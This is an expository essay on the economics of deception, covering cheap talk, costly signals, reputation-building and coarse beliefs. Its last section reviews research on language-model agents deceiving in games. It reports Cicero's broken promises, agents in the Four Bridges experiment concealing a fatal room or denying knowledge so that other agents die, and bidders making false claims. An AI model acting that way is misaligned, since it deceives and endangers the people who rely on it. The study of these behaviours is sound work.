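Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free, unverifiable and not binding. It can still be useful if interests coincide. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) describes villagers who each gain 1 from a hunt, but only if everyone joins in. Each privately knows how much effort hunting would take him, which may be slightly more than 1 on the same scale. Without talking, nobody hunts. If each first says yes or no, they all hunt whenever nobody's effort exceeds 1, because nobody gains by misreporting.

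*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between people whose interests only partly coincide. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its owner thinks every amount equally likely. She wants to pay for exactly the work it needs, and he wants her to pay for 0.12 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she pays for and the amount he or she wants. If she trusted his figure, he would overstate the work by 0.12. If she subtracted 0.12 from his figure, he would overstate the work by 0.24.

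He can be believed if he says only whether the job is small or large. She then pays for the midpoint of the range he indicates. For this to be an equilibrium, a mechanic whose car lies exactly on the boundary between the two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages. If his bias is b, he wants her to pay for the boundary plus b, so that amount must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It does only if

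length of the upper range = length of the lower range + 4b

With b = 0.12, the lengths of the two ranges add up to 1 and differ by 0.48, so the lower range runs from 0 to 0.26 and the upper one from 0.26 to 1. She pays for 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, he wants 0.38, halfway between those two amounts.

A third range would have to be 4b longer than the second, so it fits only if b is less than 1/12. At b = 0.04, four ranges fit, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. At b = 0.25 or more, he can't say anything that she should believe. His messages therefore become less precise as their interests diverge. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which he talks at random and she ignores him.

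*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the mechanic's role in an abstract version of this game. The models typically reported the true state plus their bias instead of using vague ranges. At b = 0.12, the mutual information between message and state was 82% of the maximum, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made little difference.

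The simulated receiver had been fitted to each model's messages, so it could subtract the exaggeration. Revealing everything was the sender's better strategy against this receiver, with an average loss of 0.014 instead of the 0.050 that the two ranges would have produced. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness is the better strategy.

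The models' reports were false, but a receiver who knew how they misreported would not be deceived. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) separates lying from deception by giving a sender one penalty for departing from the literal message and another for distorting the receiver's belief. The literal message contains noise because words fit the facts imperfectly. Suppose the noise and the truth each have a variance of 1. If the only penalty is for lying, with a weight of 1, the sender exaggerates by 0.5. The receiver subtracts this, and the message removes half of the variance in her estimate. Adding an equal penalty for deception raises the average exaggeration to 0.62, but the message now removes 72% of the variance because the sender corrects for some of the noise. A penalty for deception can therefore make statements less truthful while making the receiver's beliefs more accurate.

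### Signals that cost some senders more

A message can also be credible because it is hard to send. In Michael Spence's 1973 job-market model, employers can't see a worker's ability, and education is harder for less able workers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler, 2008) gives a version with simple numbers. Workers produce either 1 or 3, and competition makes employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Education doesn't affect productivity, but it costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3.

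Suppose employers pay 3 to workers with an education and 1 to those without, and studying costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. An able worker studies because he gets 3 − 1 = 2, more than the 1 he would get without an education. A less able worker would get 3 − 3 = 0, so he doesn't study. Employers can then infer ability from education with certainty. If studying cost everyone the same, they would learn nothing about ability, because all workers would study at a cost of 1 and none would at a cost of 3.

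The signal is honest, but it doesn't necessarily benefit the people who send it. If half the workers are able and nobody studies, employers pay everyone 2. Able workers are then as well off as when they study, and less able workers gain 1.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Whether a job market where no one gets an education is stable depends on what employers would think of a worker who did. Game theorists answer such questions with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies both strategies and beliefs. Each player's strategy must be the best available at every point in the game, given that player's beliefs and the others' strategies. Beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

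Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event that the strategies rule out. If nobody studies, employers may believe that a worker who did would be of average ability. They would pay him 2, and an able worker would be left with 1 after paying for his education, so he has no reason to study. The market without education is therefore an equilibrium, as is the market in which education reveals ability.

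### A defender who keeps an attacker undecided

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this concept to study a defender who knows which of two assets is real. The attacker knows only that asset A is real with probability 20% and asset B with probability 80%. She moves across a 4 × 4 grid, and at each step she can see whether the defender sends one unit of resources to A or B. The defender scores 1 for each unit he sends to the real asset before she reaches either one, and loses 25 if she reaches the real one. Her payoff is the negative of his.

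If A is real, he sends his first unit there 71% of the time. If B is real, he sends it to A 16% of the time. When the attacker sees a unit go to A, her belief in A becomes

0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 53%

When she sees it go to B, her belief in A falls to 8%. These beliefs average to 20%, as they must.

In one line of play, she sees the defender send the first unit to A. The defender then keeps sending units there whichever asset is real, so she learns nothing more. She reaches a square from which she can turn towards either asset. The table gives the defender's payoffs.

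| Attacker's choice | If A is real | If B is real | Average at a belief of 53% in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Go to B | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

Since the averages are equal, she has no reason to prefer either asset. If her belief in A were higher, she would go to A, and if it were lower, she would go to B. Either way, the defender's average payoff at this square would be worse.

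Over the whole game, the defender's expected payoff is −16.68. If both players knew which asset was real, it would be −20.6, so his private knowledge is worth 3.92 to him even though the attacker knows his strategy. Always sending resources to the real asset would also give him −16.68 against her equilibrium strategy. He randomizes because she could otherwise identify the real asset from the first unit and go straight to it, which would lower his payoff to −20.6.

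Pan and colleagues criticize planners that maximize a separate measure of deception, which they say produces "deception for the sake of deception." In this game, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees him an average of at least −16.68, and no other strategy guarantees more. Adding a reward for deception therefore can't raise his guarantee, and will lower it if he wastes resources on a decoy as a result. Making her as uncertain as possible would leave him worse off. If her belief were exactly 50% at the square where she chooses, she would go to B and he would get −10.5 instead of −9.6.

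The experiments support this claim only indirectly, because they don't include a planner with such a reward. The nearest comparison is a defender who always sends resources to the decoy. He gets −16.88 against the equilibrium attacker, which is only slightly worse.

### Knowing how people behave on average

Some observers fall between a judge who knows the exact strategy and a seller with the wrong model, because their knowledge is accurate but coarse. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) gives the example of someone who trusts people who look her in the eye.

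Suppose half the people she meets are honest and half are manipulative. Honest people enjoy eye contact and always make it. Manipulative people slightly dislike it, so they make it only when they have something to sell, which is in 20% of conversations. She buys only if she is at least 75% sure that the seller is honest. She knows how often each kind of person makes eye contact overall, but doesn't separate sales from other conversations. When a seller looks her in the eye, her belief that he is honest is

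0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

She buys, but her belief should be 50%, because every seller makes eye contact. Her beliefs average to 50% over all conversations, but they are too high in sales, where she acts on them, and too low in the others. The trick would fail if more than a third of conversations were sales, because eye contact would then no longer raise her belief to 75%.

If the buyer knew how sellers behave, manipulative sellers would make eye contact only a third of the time in equilibrium. Her belief after eye contact would be exactly 75%, and she would sometimes refuse to buy.

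This is an equilibrium approach to deception, and Ettinger and Jehiel also apply it to bargaining in *A Theory of Deception* (2010). Every player has correct statistics and makes the best use of them, but some players lump different situations together. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behavior by character and overlook the situation. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), Jehiel argues that people in complex environments rely on broad averages because they can't gather enough evidence about every situation.

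In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested the idea with senders who made a series of statements, one of which mattered more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, senders with bad intentions told the truth until the important statement and then lied. This strategy earned more than the others observed, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious about the important statement. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely, but not the standard equilibrium.

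### Which deceptions need a mistaken victim

An observer whose average belief in the truth falls must have the wrong model of the planner. The man in the hall who always bluffs, the robot arm that fooled everyone in the first round, and the bargainer who posed as a random sender all relied on their victims not knowing the strategy.

The buyer can benefit even when he doesn't mislead the seller. When the orange is 9 steps away, his choice of the apple misleads a level 0 seller but not a level 2 seller, yet both ask the same price. He needs the seller to be uncertain, which she can be even with a perfectly accurate model of him.

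A known strategy can also mislead on particular occasions. If asset B is real, the defender still sends his first unit to A 16% of the time, which lowers the attacker's belief that B is real from 80% to 47%. The other 84% of the time, that belief rises to 92%, so on average it rises to 85%.

Real victims of deception may not know the deceiver's strategy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, points out that equilibrium requires players to be rational and to have correct beliefs about each other. If two players' interests are directly opposed, free messages carry no information in equilibrium, so the receiver ignores them. Yet in 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans concentrated their defenses at Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy.

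Even a true signal can mislead a receiver who has the wrong model of the sender. Crawford describes an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the general Kongming lies in wait on one of two roads and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, assumes that the fires are a bluff, takes that road and is caught.

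## A chain store building a reputation for toughness

The prosecutor could persuade the judge because the law made him report whatever he found. Nothing similar forces a chain store to carry out a threatened price war, so a competitor may not believe the threat. But the chain faces many competitors in turn, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones. By fighting the first few, it may change what later competitors believe about its type.

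### Why the last town matters

Suppose a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local entrepreneur decides whether to open a competing shop. If she does, the chain either shares the market with her or fights her with very low prices. The payoffs below follow the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by Kreps and Wilson (1982).

| What happens | Chain's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
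|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 2 | 0 |
| She enters and the chain shares | 0 | 0.5 |
| She enters and the chain fights | −1 | −0.5 |

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed that under standard game theory the chain never fights, even though fighting in the first town would lose it 1 there and could gain it 2 in every later town. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market, and the entrepreneur enters because she expects that. In the town before, a fight would not change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so all 20 entrepreneurs enter and the chain earns nothing.

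Selten doubted that people would behave this way and thought that explaining their behavior would take a theory of limited rationality. In *Lecture 9* of a game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) asks what an entrant should do if the chain has fought all 100 entrants before her. By backward induction she should enter, but predictions based on the same reasoning were wrong for all 100 earlier entrants.

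### A small chance that the chain likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but made the entrants slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs, as did Milgrom and Roberts (1982) in a companion article. Suppose the entrants think there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing and always fights. Otherwise it is ordinary and has the payoffs in the table. If the chain ever shares, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and Selten's argument applies to the remaining towns. As long as it keeps fighting, the entrants can't tell it from a tough chain.

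Let b be the entrant's payoff when the chain shares, p her belief that it is tough, and f the probability that it will fight her, whichever type it is. Entering is worth

b · (1 − f) + (b − 1) · f = b − f

so she enters if f is less than b. In the last town only a tough chain fights, which makes f equal to p, and she enters if p is less than b.

With two towns left, an ordinary chain will fight if that keeps the last entrant out. It always fights if p is above b, and randomizes if p is below b. If it always fought when p is below b, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the fight would be wasted. But if only tough chains fought, a single fight would prove toughness, and an ordinary chain would fight too, losing 1 now to gain 2 in the next town. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's belief to exactly b. By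 Bayes' rule, her belief after a fight is p/f, where f is the overall probability of a fight, so f must be p/b. The entrant with two towns left therefore enters if p/b is less than b, or p < b².

Each additional town adds another factor of b. With n towns left, counting the current one, an entrant enters only if

p < bⁿ

In the example, b is 0.5 and p is 10%. The threshold is 12.5% with three towns left and 6.25% with four, so entrants stay out as long as at least four towns remain. The chain has the first 17 towns to itself and earns 34 instead of nothing. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness would keep entrants out while ten or more towns remained.

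In those 17 towns the chain never fights, and the entrants' belief that it is tough stays at 10%. They stay out because they can work out that an ordinary chain would probably fight too.

### How beliefs move near the end

The table follows the example through the last towns, assuming that the chain fights whenever someone enters.

| Towns left | Belief that the chain is tough | Chance of a fight if she enters | What the entrant does | Chance that an ordinary chain would fight | Belief after a fight |
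|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | Stays out | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 80% | Stays out | 78% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | Enters | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | Tosses a coin | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Tosses a coin | 0% | 100% |

With three towns left, the belief rises to 25% if the chain fights, which happens 40% of the time, and otherwise falls to zero. It still averages 10%, as it must when observers know the strategy. After a fight, the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. She stays out half the time, which makes an ordinary chain indifferent about fighting in the first place, since a fight loses 1 and has an even chance of gaining 2. If she stays out, the belief remains at 25%, which is too low to deter the last entrant.

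The result holds only if the chain is patient enough. An ordinary chain that values the next town's profit at less than a third of this town's would share the market with the first entrant. But the result doesn't require entrants to be unsure of the chain's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that every entrant could know the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. The chain would then fight any entrant to protect its reputation with the others, so each entrant would stay out.

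A chain store does worse against an opponent who has her own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider a single entrant who challenges the chain repeatedly and may be tough herself, meaning that she gains from entering even if the chain fights. In a version with many small encounters in quick succession, if each side initially thinks the other is 10% likely to be tough, the entrant backs down at once 68% of the time. Otherwise the two fight until one gives in, and once the fight has begun, an ordinary chain's expected losses equal its expected gains. Its expected earnings over the whole game are therefore 68% of what it would earn if the entrant always stayed out.

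### A limit on how often the chain has to fight

These results depend on which unusual type of chain the entrants think they might face. For example, a small chance that the chain always shares the market would not deter any of them. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could produce almost any outcome by choosing which small uncertainty to assume.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a guarantee that holds whatever other types the entrants consider, as long as they give some probability to the type that the long-lived player would most like to be committed to, here a chain that always fights. To prove it, they calculate what an ordinary chain would earn by fighting every entrant. Each fight divides the entrants' belief in the committed type by the probability they had given to a fight. Someone who enters must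 have thought a fight no more than 50% likely, so each fight at least doubles that belief. Starting from 10%, the belief can double only three times without passing 100%, so the chain has to fight at most three entrants, however long the game lasts.

Suppose there is no last town, and the chain values each town's profit at δ times the previous town's. In the worst case, the three fights come first. Its average payoff per town is then

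(1 − δ³) · (−1) + δ³ · 2

which is 1.91 when δ is 0.99 and approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. Since the chain could always follow this policy, it can't earn less in any Nash equilibrium. In the general formula, which Manea (2016) derives in *Reputation*, a number that depends on the prior but not on δ takes the place of 3.

The guarantee applies only to the chain's earnings. As Wolitzky notes, it doesn't imply that an ordinary chain fights every entrant in every equilibrium. The fights also need only convince entrants that the chain will fight the next entrant, not that it is tough.

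A planner can't build a reputation for something that observers never see. For example, a baker can't show that his bread is good if nobody buys it. Fudenberg and Levine have to modify their result for games of this kind. The planner also has to survive long enough to build the reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives the example of a central bank that a successful attack on its currency could bring down. The guarantee is weak if the game is likely to end before the third fight.

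### Reputations that wear out

Entrants can easily tell a price war from a shared market, but customers often have only a rough idea of what a business did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that when others observe the planner's actions this imprecisely, a reputation for behavior that isn't in the planner's immediate interest eventually disappears.

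The payoffs in their example would fit a restaurant. Customers order the expensive menu when they think careful cooking is more likely than not. The restaurant then earns 2 from an evening of careful cooking and 3 from a careless one. If they order the cheap menu, it earns 0 from careful cooking and 1 from careless cooking. Suppose careful cooking produces a good meal 80% of the time and careless cooking 40%, and customers see only how past meals turned out.

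Once customers are 99% sure that the restaurant always cooks carefully, one bad meal lowers their belief only to 97%, even if they assume that any other restaurant would be careless. A careless evening therefore gains the restaurant 1 and risks little. An ordinary restaurant will keep cooking carelessly on some evenings, and over the years customers will learn from the share of bad meals that it is ordinary. If customers could see into the kitchen, one careless evening would expose the restaurant, so it would have a reason to stay careful and its reputation could last forever.

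This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which Fudenberg and Levine extended to imperfect observation in 1992. The decline comes late, so a patient restaurant can still expect an average of close to 2 per evening, measured from opening night. Customers who arrive in later years don't get the same protection.

Wolitzky describes two ways in which reputations can last. If there is always a small chance that the restaurant has changed hands, customers never become certain of its type, so it always has a reason to maintain its reputation. Reputations can also last if customers see only a business's recent record. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers' trust grows with the time since the business last exploited them. As soon as its visible record is clean, it exploits them again, and the cycle restarts.

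### An honest mechanic whom nobody hires

An honest expert's desire for a good reputation can also destroy all the value of his work, as Ely and Välimäki (2003) show in *Bad Reputation*. Wolitzky (2024) presents their model in *Lecture 10*, with a car mechanic as the expert. Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the customer, and the wrong one is worth −2. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but not which ones the cars needed.

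A good mechanic with only one customer would always choose the right repair. The customer would hire him as long as she put the chance that he was bad below two-thirds.

Suppose a mechanic serves a long series of customers, and ten engine replacements in a row would convince them that he is bad. A good mechanic has replaced nine in a row, and the next car really needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 but proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. Assuming that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself, he prefers the tune-up if he values each future job at more than three-quarters of the one before.

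The tenth customer can predict that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and that a bad one will give her an engine. Either way she expects to lose 0.5, so she stays away. Nine engine replacements are now enough to end a good mechanic's career, so after eight he is tempted to do a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so nobody ever hires him, even if the initial chance that he is bad is tiny. If customers don't always hire a mechanic who has proved he is good, he may get some work, but the value of his career still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

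The useless tune-up is an honest signal, because it gives customers a true belief about the mechanic's character. It harms them because the easiest way for him to look different from a bad mechanic is to do the wrong job. A small chance that the mechanic always chooses the right repair, regardless of his reputation, changes nothing, but the market recovers if customers think that chance is at least one-third. Ely and Välimäki also show that everyone can avoid the loss if customers have long-run interests too, because a customer who will return can accept one bad repair to learn what kind of mechanic she is dealing with.

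### Borrowers who repay until near the end

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game to test whether people imitate a committed type. In each of eight periods, a lender chose whether to lend, and the borrower then repaid or kept the money. Borrowers usually earned more by keeping the money, but there was a small, known probability that a borrower would earn more by repaying. In equilibrium, borrowers with the usual payoffs should repay in the early periods and default increasingly often towards the end.

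After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly this way, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than they should have. Their behavior makes sense if lenders believed that, besides the borrowers whom the experimenters had given a reason to repay, another 17% would want to. Camerer and Weigelt call this extra belief a "homemade" prior. In the chain-store example, adding 17 points to the entrants' initial belief would be enough to keep them out of every town except the last.

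Camerer and Weigelt estimated the 17% from the behavior it explains, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be. Behavior was similar in a later experiment with the same payoffs. But when the experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior shifted in a direction the theory did not predict, and homemade priors could not explain the shift.

### Coaxing an investor

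In the trust game described earlier, each pair played once. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, model a version with ten rounds as an interactive POMDP. In each round an investor receives 20 units and sends the trustee as many as she likes. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. His payoff is

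his money − α · (the amount by which he is ahead of her)

where α is 0 for a greedy trustee, 0.4 for a pragmatic one and 1 for a guilty one. (This kind of guilt is a dislike of having more than the other person, not of disappointing her.)

If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee holds 60. Returning half is worth 30 to any trustee. Keeping everything is worth 60 to a greedy trustee, 36 to a pragmatic one and nothing to a guilty one. A pragmatic trustee therefore gives up only 6 by imitating a guilty one, and he gets it back if the investor keeps sending money.

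Whether he does this depends on his level. A level 0 trustee doesn't consider how his returns affect the investor's beliefs. In simulations, a level 1 trustee first returns more than a fair share, which Hula and colleagues call coaxing, and later keeps more for himself. A level 0 investor believes until almost the end that a pragmatic trustee is guilty. A level 2 investor stays unsure and cuts her investments soon after he turns greedy. Coaxing can also be honest, since guilty level 1 trustees use it to get a cautious investor to cooperate sooner.

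How long the trustee cooperates before exploiting the investor depends on how far ahead he plans. A trustee who looks seven rounds ahead waits until he has built up trust, while one who looks only two rounds ahead starts too early and builds much less. A level 1 trustee who plans seven rounds ahead can even exploit a level 2 investor who plans two rounds ahead for almost the whole game, although she reasons more deeply than he does and understands coaxing. Players in the model assume that their partner plans as far ahead as they do, so she probably expects a deceiver to give himself away sooner.

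Hula and colleagues then fitted the model to 195 pairs of people who had played the game. On average, it assigned a probability of about 31% to the choices people made, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. An earlier version with a two-round horizon had not predicted trustees' choices significantly better than chance. But the longer horizon can't explain all of the improvement, because a new two-round version with noisier choices also beat chance.

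The fitted horizons are also hard to interpret. Investors seemed to plan less far ahead when the trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often disrupts relationships, than when the trustee was an anonymous healthy partner. They may really have stopped planning, since planning around an erratic partner is of little use. However, when Hula and colleagues ran the fitting method on simulated games, it often mistook far-sighted investors for short-sighted ones if their trustee was short-sighted.

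### When a reputation is true

If someone unexpectedly enters with ten towns left, an ordinary chain would earn 11 over the rest of the game by fighting and nothing by sharing. Entrants are therefore right to expect it to fight, even though it doesn't like fighting. Its reputation works as a commitment because losing it would be so expensive, and this doesn't depend on anyone believing something false.

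With three towns left, an ordinary chain no longer has an incentive to fight, because fighting and sharing are worth the same to it. If it does fight, it raises the next entrant's belief that it is tough from 10% to 25%, knowing that it isn't. It is trying to mislead her, even though her belief is right on average, since a quarter of the chains that fight at this point are tough. The pragmatic trustee goes further with a level 0 investor, who has the wrong model of him. He intends her to expect returns that he won't make.

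A chain can also commit itself to fighting by changing its payoffs. Kreps and Wilson discuss earlier work by Spence and Dixit on companies that expand capacity before a competitor arrives, so that fighting becomes the most profitable response. A chain that has done this will fight even in the last town. But Kreps and Wilson argue that when a company faces many entrants, the investment may only need to make fighting possible and a little more believable. They write that "the appearance and not the reality" may matter for deterrence. In the first 17 towns, an observer can't tell a chain that is committed to fighting from one that only appears to be, because nobody enters and neither chain has to fight.

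## Language-model agents in games and in a software project

Theorists chose the payoffs and depth of reasoning for the chain store and the trustee, so they knew when a misleading act was deliberate. Researchers who study language models have to infer intent from the models' messages and actions. They also have to establish whether someone told the model to deceive or only gave it a task in which success depended on what others believed.

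### Cicero and its honest plans

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. They can break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a 2022 paper by researchers at Meta, describes an AI player called Cicero. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero's average score was more than twice that of its human opponents.

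Cicero's planner predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation, and chose a move for Cicero. It passed that move, along with a move for the player Cicero was writing to, to a language model, which wrote a message that fitted both. Meta's team wanted these messages to be honest, so they used human messages that seemed truthful to teach the system how words relate to moves, and during play they gave the language model the move Cicero intended at that moment.

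Cicero could still conceal its plans. Another part of the system estimated how each draft message would change the other players' moves and discarded drafts that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack. Cicero could also break a promise without having lied when it made it, because it replanned as the game went on and did not have to follow its earlier plans.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI deception*, a 2024 survey, that Cicero planned some of its deception in advance. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England trusted the promise, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. A change of plan doesn't explain this well, because the agreement with Germany came first. But Cicero's language model didn't always follow the plan it received from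 the planner, so the transcript alone can't show that the planner set out to mislead England.

Also in 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero's communication in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran two dozen games with human players and translated the messages into a formal notation to compare what players said with what they did. They concluded that Cicero won through its strategy and had limited ability to deceive or persuade. Nobody had told Cicero to deceive or rewarded it specifically for doing so, although deceiving successfully could help it win.

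Other researchers rewarded deception directly. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser trained agents in a game where players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side. An agent earned a bonus for actions that it estimated made others less likely to infer its role. The bonus produced deception and improved the agent's results. In the Avalon experiments by Sane and colleagues, however, a learner rewarded for hiding its role won no more often than an ordinary one.

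### Vague talk in Among Us

Language models can play a game without being trained on it, because a prompt can give them the rules and a goal. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Each game had four to eight players. Most were crewmates, who had to complete tasks, and the rest were impostors, who had to kill crewmates without getting caught. After someone reported a body, the survivors could each speak three times before voting on whom to eject.

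The prompts didn't tell impostors to lie, but they set the goal of avoiding detection, which gave impostors an incentive to deceive. A second language model, Gemini, sorted the statements by type. Of those it counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks, and only 2.2% were false statements. Neither kind was reliably linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger see the equivocation as a defensive habit of models trained to avoid open falsehoods, not as deliberate lying.

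The study can't distinguish such a habit from ordinary vagueness. Gemini judged the wording of statements, and a player may say it "didn't really see" something because it is hiding a murder or because it has nothing to report. Equivocation was the most common label for both impostors and crewmates, although crewmates had no role to hide. Equivocation was also more common in games with more ejections, which the researchers attribute to social pressure. But every ejection follows a meeting, so those games probably contained more talk of all kinds.

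### One player knows which room is fatal

A later experiment, *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), made it easier to tell what a player was hiding. Four language-model agents faced four rooms, three with food and one fatal. They talked for 35 seconds, and then each voted for a room to enter. An agent scored 2 if it was alone with food, 1 if it shared with one other agent, 0 if it shared with two or more others, and −1 in the fatal room. One agent, the informed agent, received a private message identifying the fatal room. The others didn't know that anyone had this information.

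If the informed agent says nothing and the four agents take a room each, it scores 2 and the group scores 5. If it warns the others and they believe it, the four agents have to fit into three rooms, so two of them share. The group's score rises to 6, but the informed agent's expected score falls to 1.5 if chance decides who shares. It still scores 2 only if it gets a room to itself.

The prompt told each agent to maximize its score and didn't mention deception. Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times, against the same mixture of opponents. Casey and colleagues classified 73% of the 392 games as deceptive. The share was 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which usually named the fatal room outright.

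The researchers count any failure to share or use the information for the others' benefit as deception. In almost all of the deceptive games, the informed agent either proposed the fatal room to another agent, or kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. Only one game was classified as involving a false statement. An agent that hears "you take the east room" already thinks that room is 25% likely to be fatal, and if it assumes that nobody knows more than it does, the proposal gives it no reason to change that estimate. By a stricter definition, most of this behavior is concealment. It works because the others falsely believe that no one is informed, a belief the experimenters gave them.

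The informed agent received repeated reminders of which room was fatal, so ignorance can't explain its behavior. A panel of three other language models labeled each message without knowing who sent it or which room was fatal, and fixed rules then compared the labels with the facts. The agents also wrote private notes, which the classification ignored. In one, Claude Opus 5 wrote that whoever took the east room would die but that this was "not my problem." However, some agents may have stayed silent out of misplaced obedience, since the prompt stressed that the information was private. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 noted that revealing it might be against the rules.

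Honest warnings helped surprisingly little. At least one uninformed agent entered the fatal room in 81% of the games in which the informed agent named it, compared with 95% of the other games. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that didn't. The uninformed agents had no accurate explanation for the warning, just as the receiver had no hypothesis for a sender that imitated a random one. In a related test, one agent replied that nobody could identify the room from outside, so the warning must be a trick to keep others out of a food room.

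Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was fatal, without saying which agent. The scoring stayed the same, but the rate of deceptive behavior fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. Among games with an honest informed agent, the share in which someone entered the fatal room fell from 88% to 0.4%. Outright lying increased, though, with the number of games classed as containing a false statement rising from one to 42. In 39 of these, the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked. The researchers suspect that direct questions caused both changes, because an agent that is questioned can no longer simply stay quiet.

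They also tried two methods of making a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. Steering shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and the other method trains it further on honest answers. The other three players were copies of a different model, Gemma 4.

| Informed agent | Acted deceptively | Someone else entered the fatal room | Informed agent was alone with food |
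|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Weakest steering | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Second-weakest steering | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Second-strongest steering | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

The last column shows how much the informed agent loses by being honest when others believe it. Among the eight larger models, the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of games. This rate differed little between honest and deceptive play, in part because the other agents so often ignored its warnings. The Gemma agents doubted warnings less and moved faster than the Qwen agents, so they often reached the safe rooms first.

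### Bidders who revise their strategies

*Evolving Deception* lets an agent learn from one contest before the next, whereas each game in Four Bridges was separate. In each of its 50 scenarios, two language-model agents bid for a contract, such as a technology project. Each bidder has a private profile with its true skills, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who chooses a winner based on what the bidders say, and an auditor, who then compares their claims with the profiles.

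After a session, the agent reviews what both bidders said and how well it did, then rewrites its own instructions. In different conditions, the researchers allowed deception, left it unmentioned, encouraged it during the review, or encouraged honesty instead. The goal was to win in every condition. A bidder has no reputation to protect because the client never discovers false claims.

The table gives the range across six models when the instructions didn't mention deception.

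| Measure | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The paper presents this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, but most sessions already contained a false claim before any agent had revised anything. The revision made false claims more frequent. It may also have improved the bids in other ways, since agents guided towards honesty also won often, and Gemini won every contest after such guidance. However, Gemini and Kimi still made more than five deceptive claims per session after being guided towards honesty, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided revision, although they made them in fewer turns.

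The experiment also included only one revision, so it can't confirm the paper's suggestion that deception is a stable end point. Strategies learned under encouragement to deceive did transfer well. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with these strategies, while Qwen won 67% of the time with a strategy learned under encouragement to be honest.

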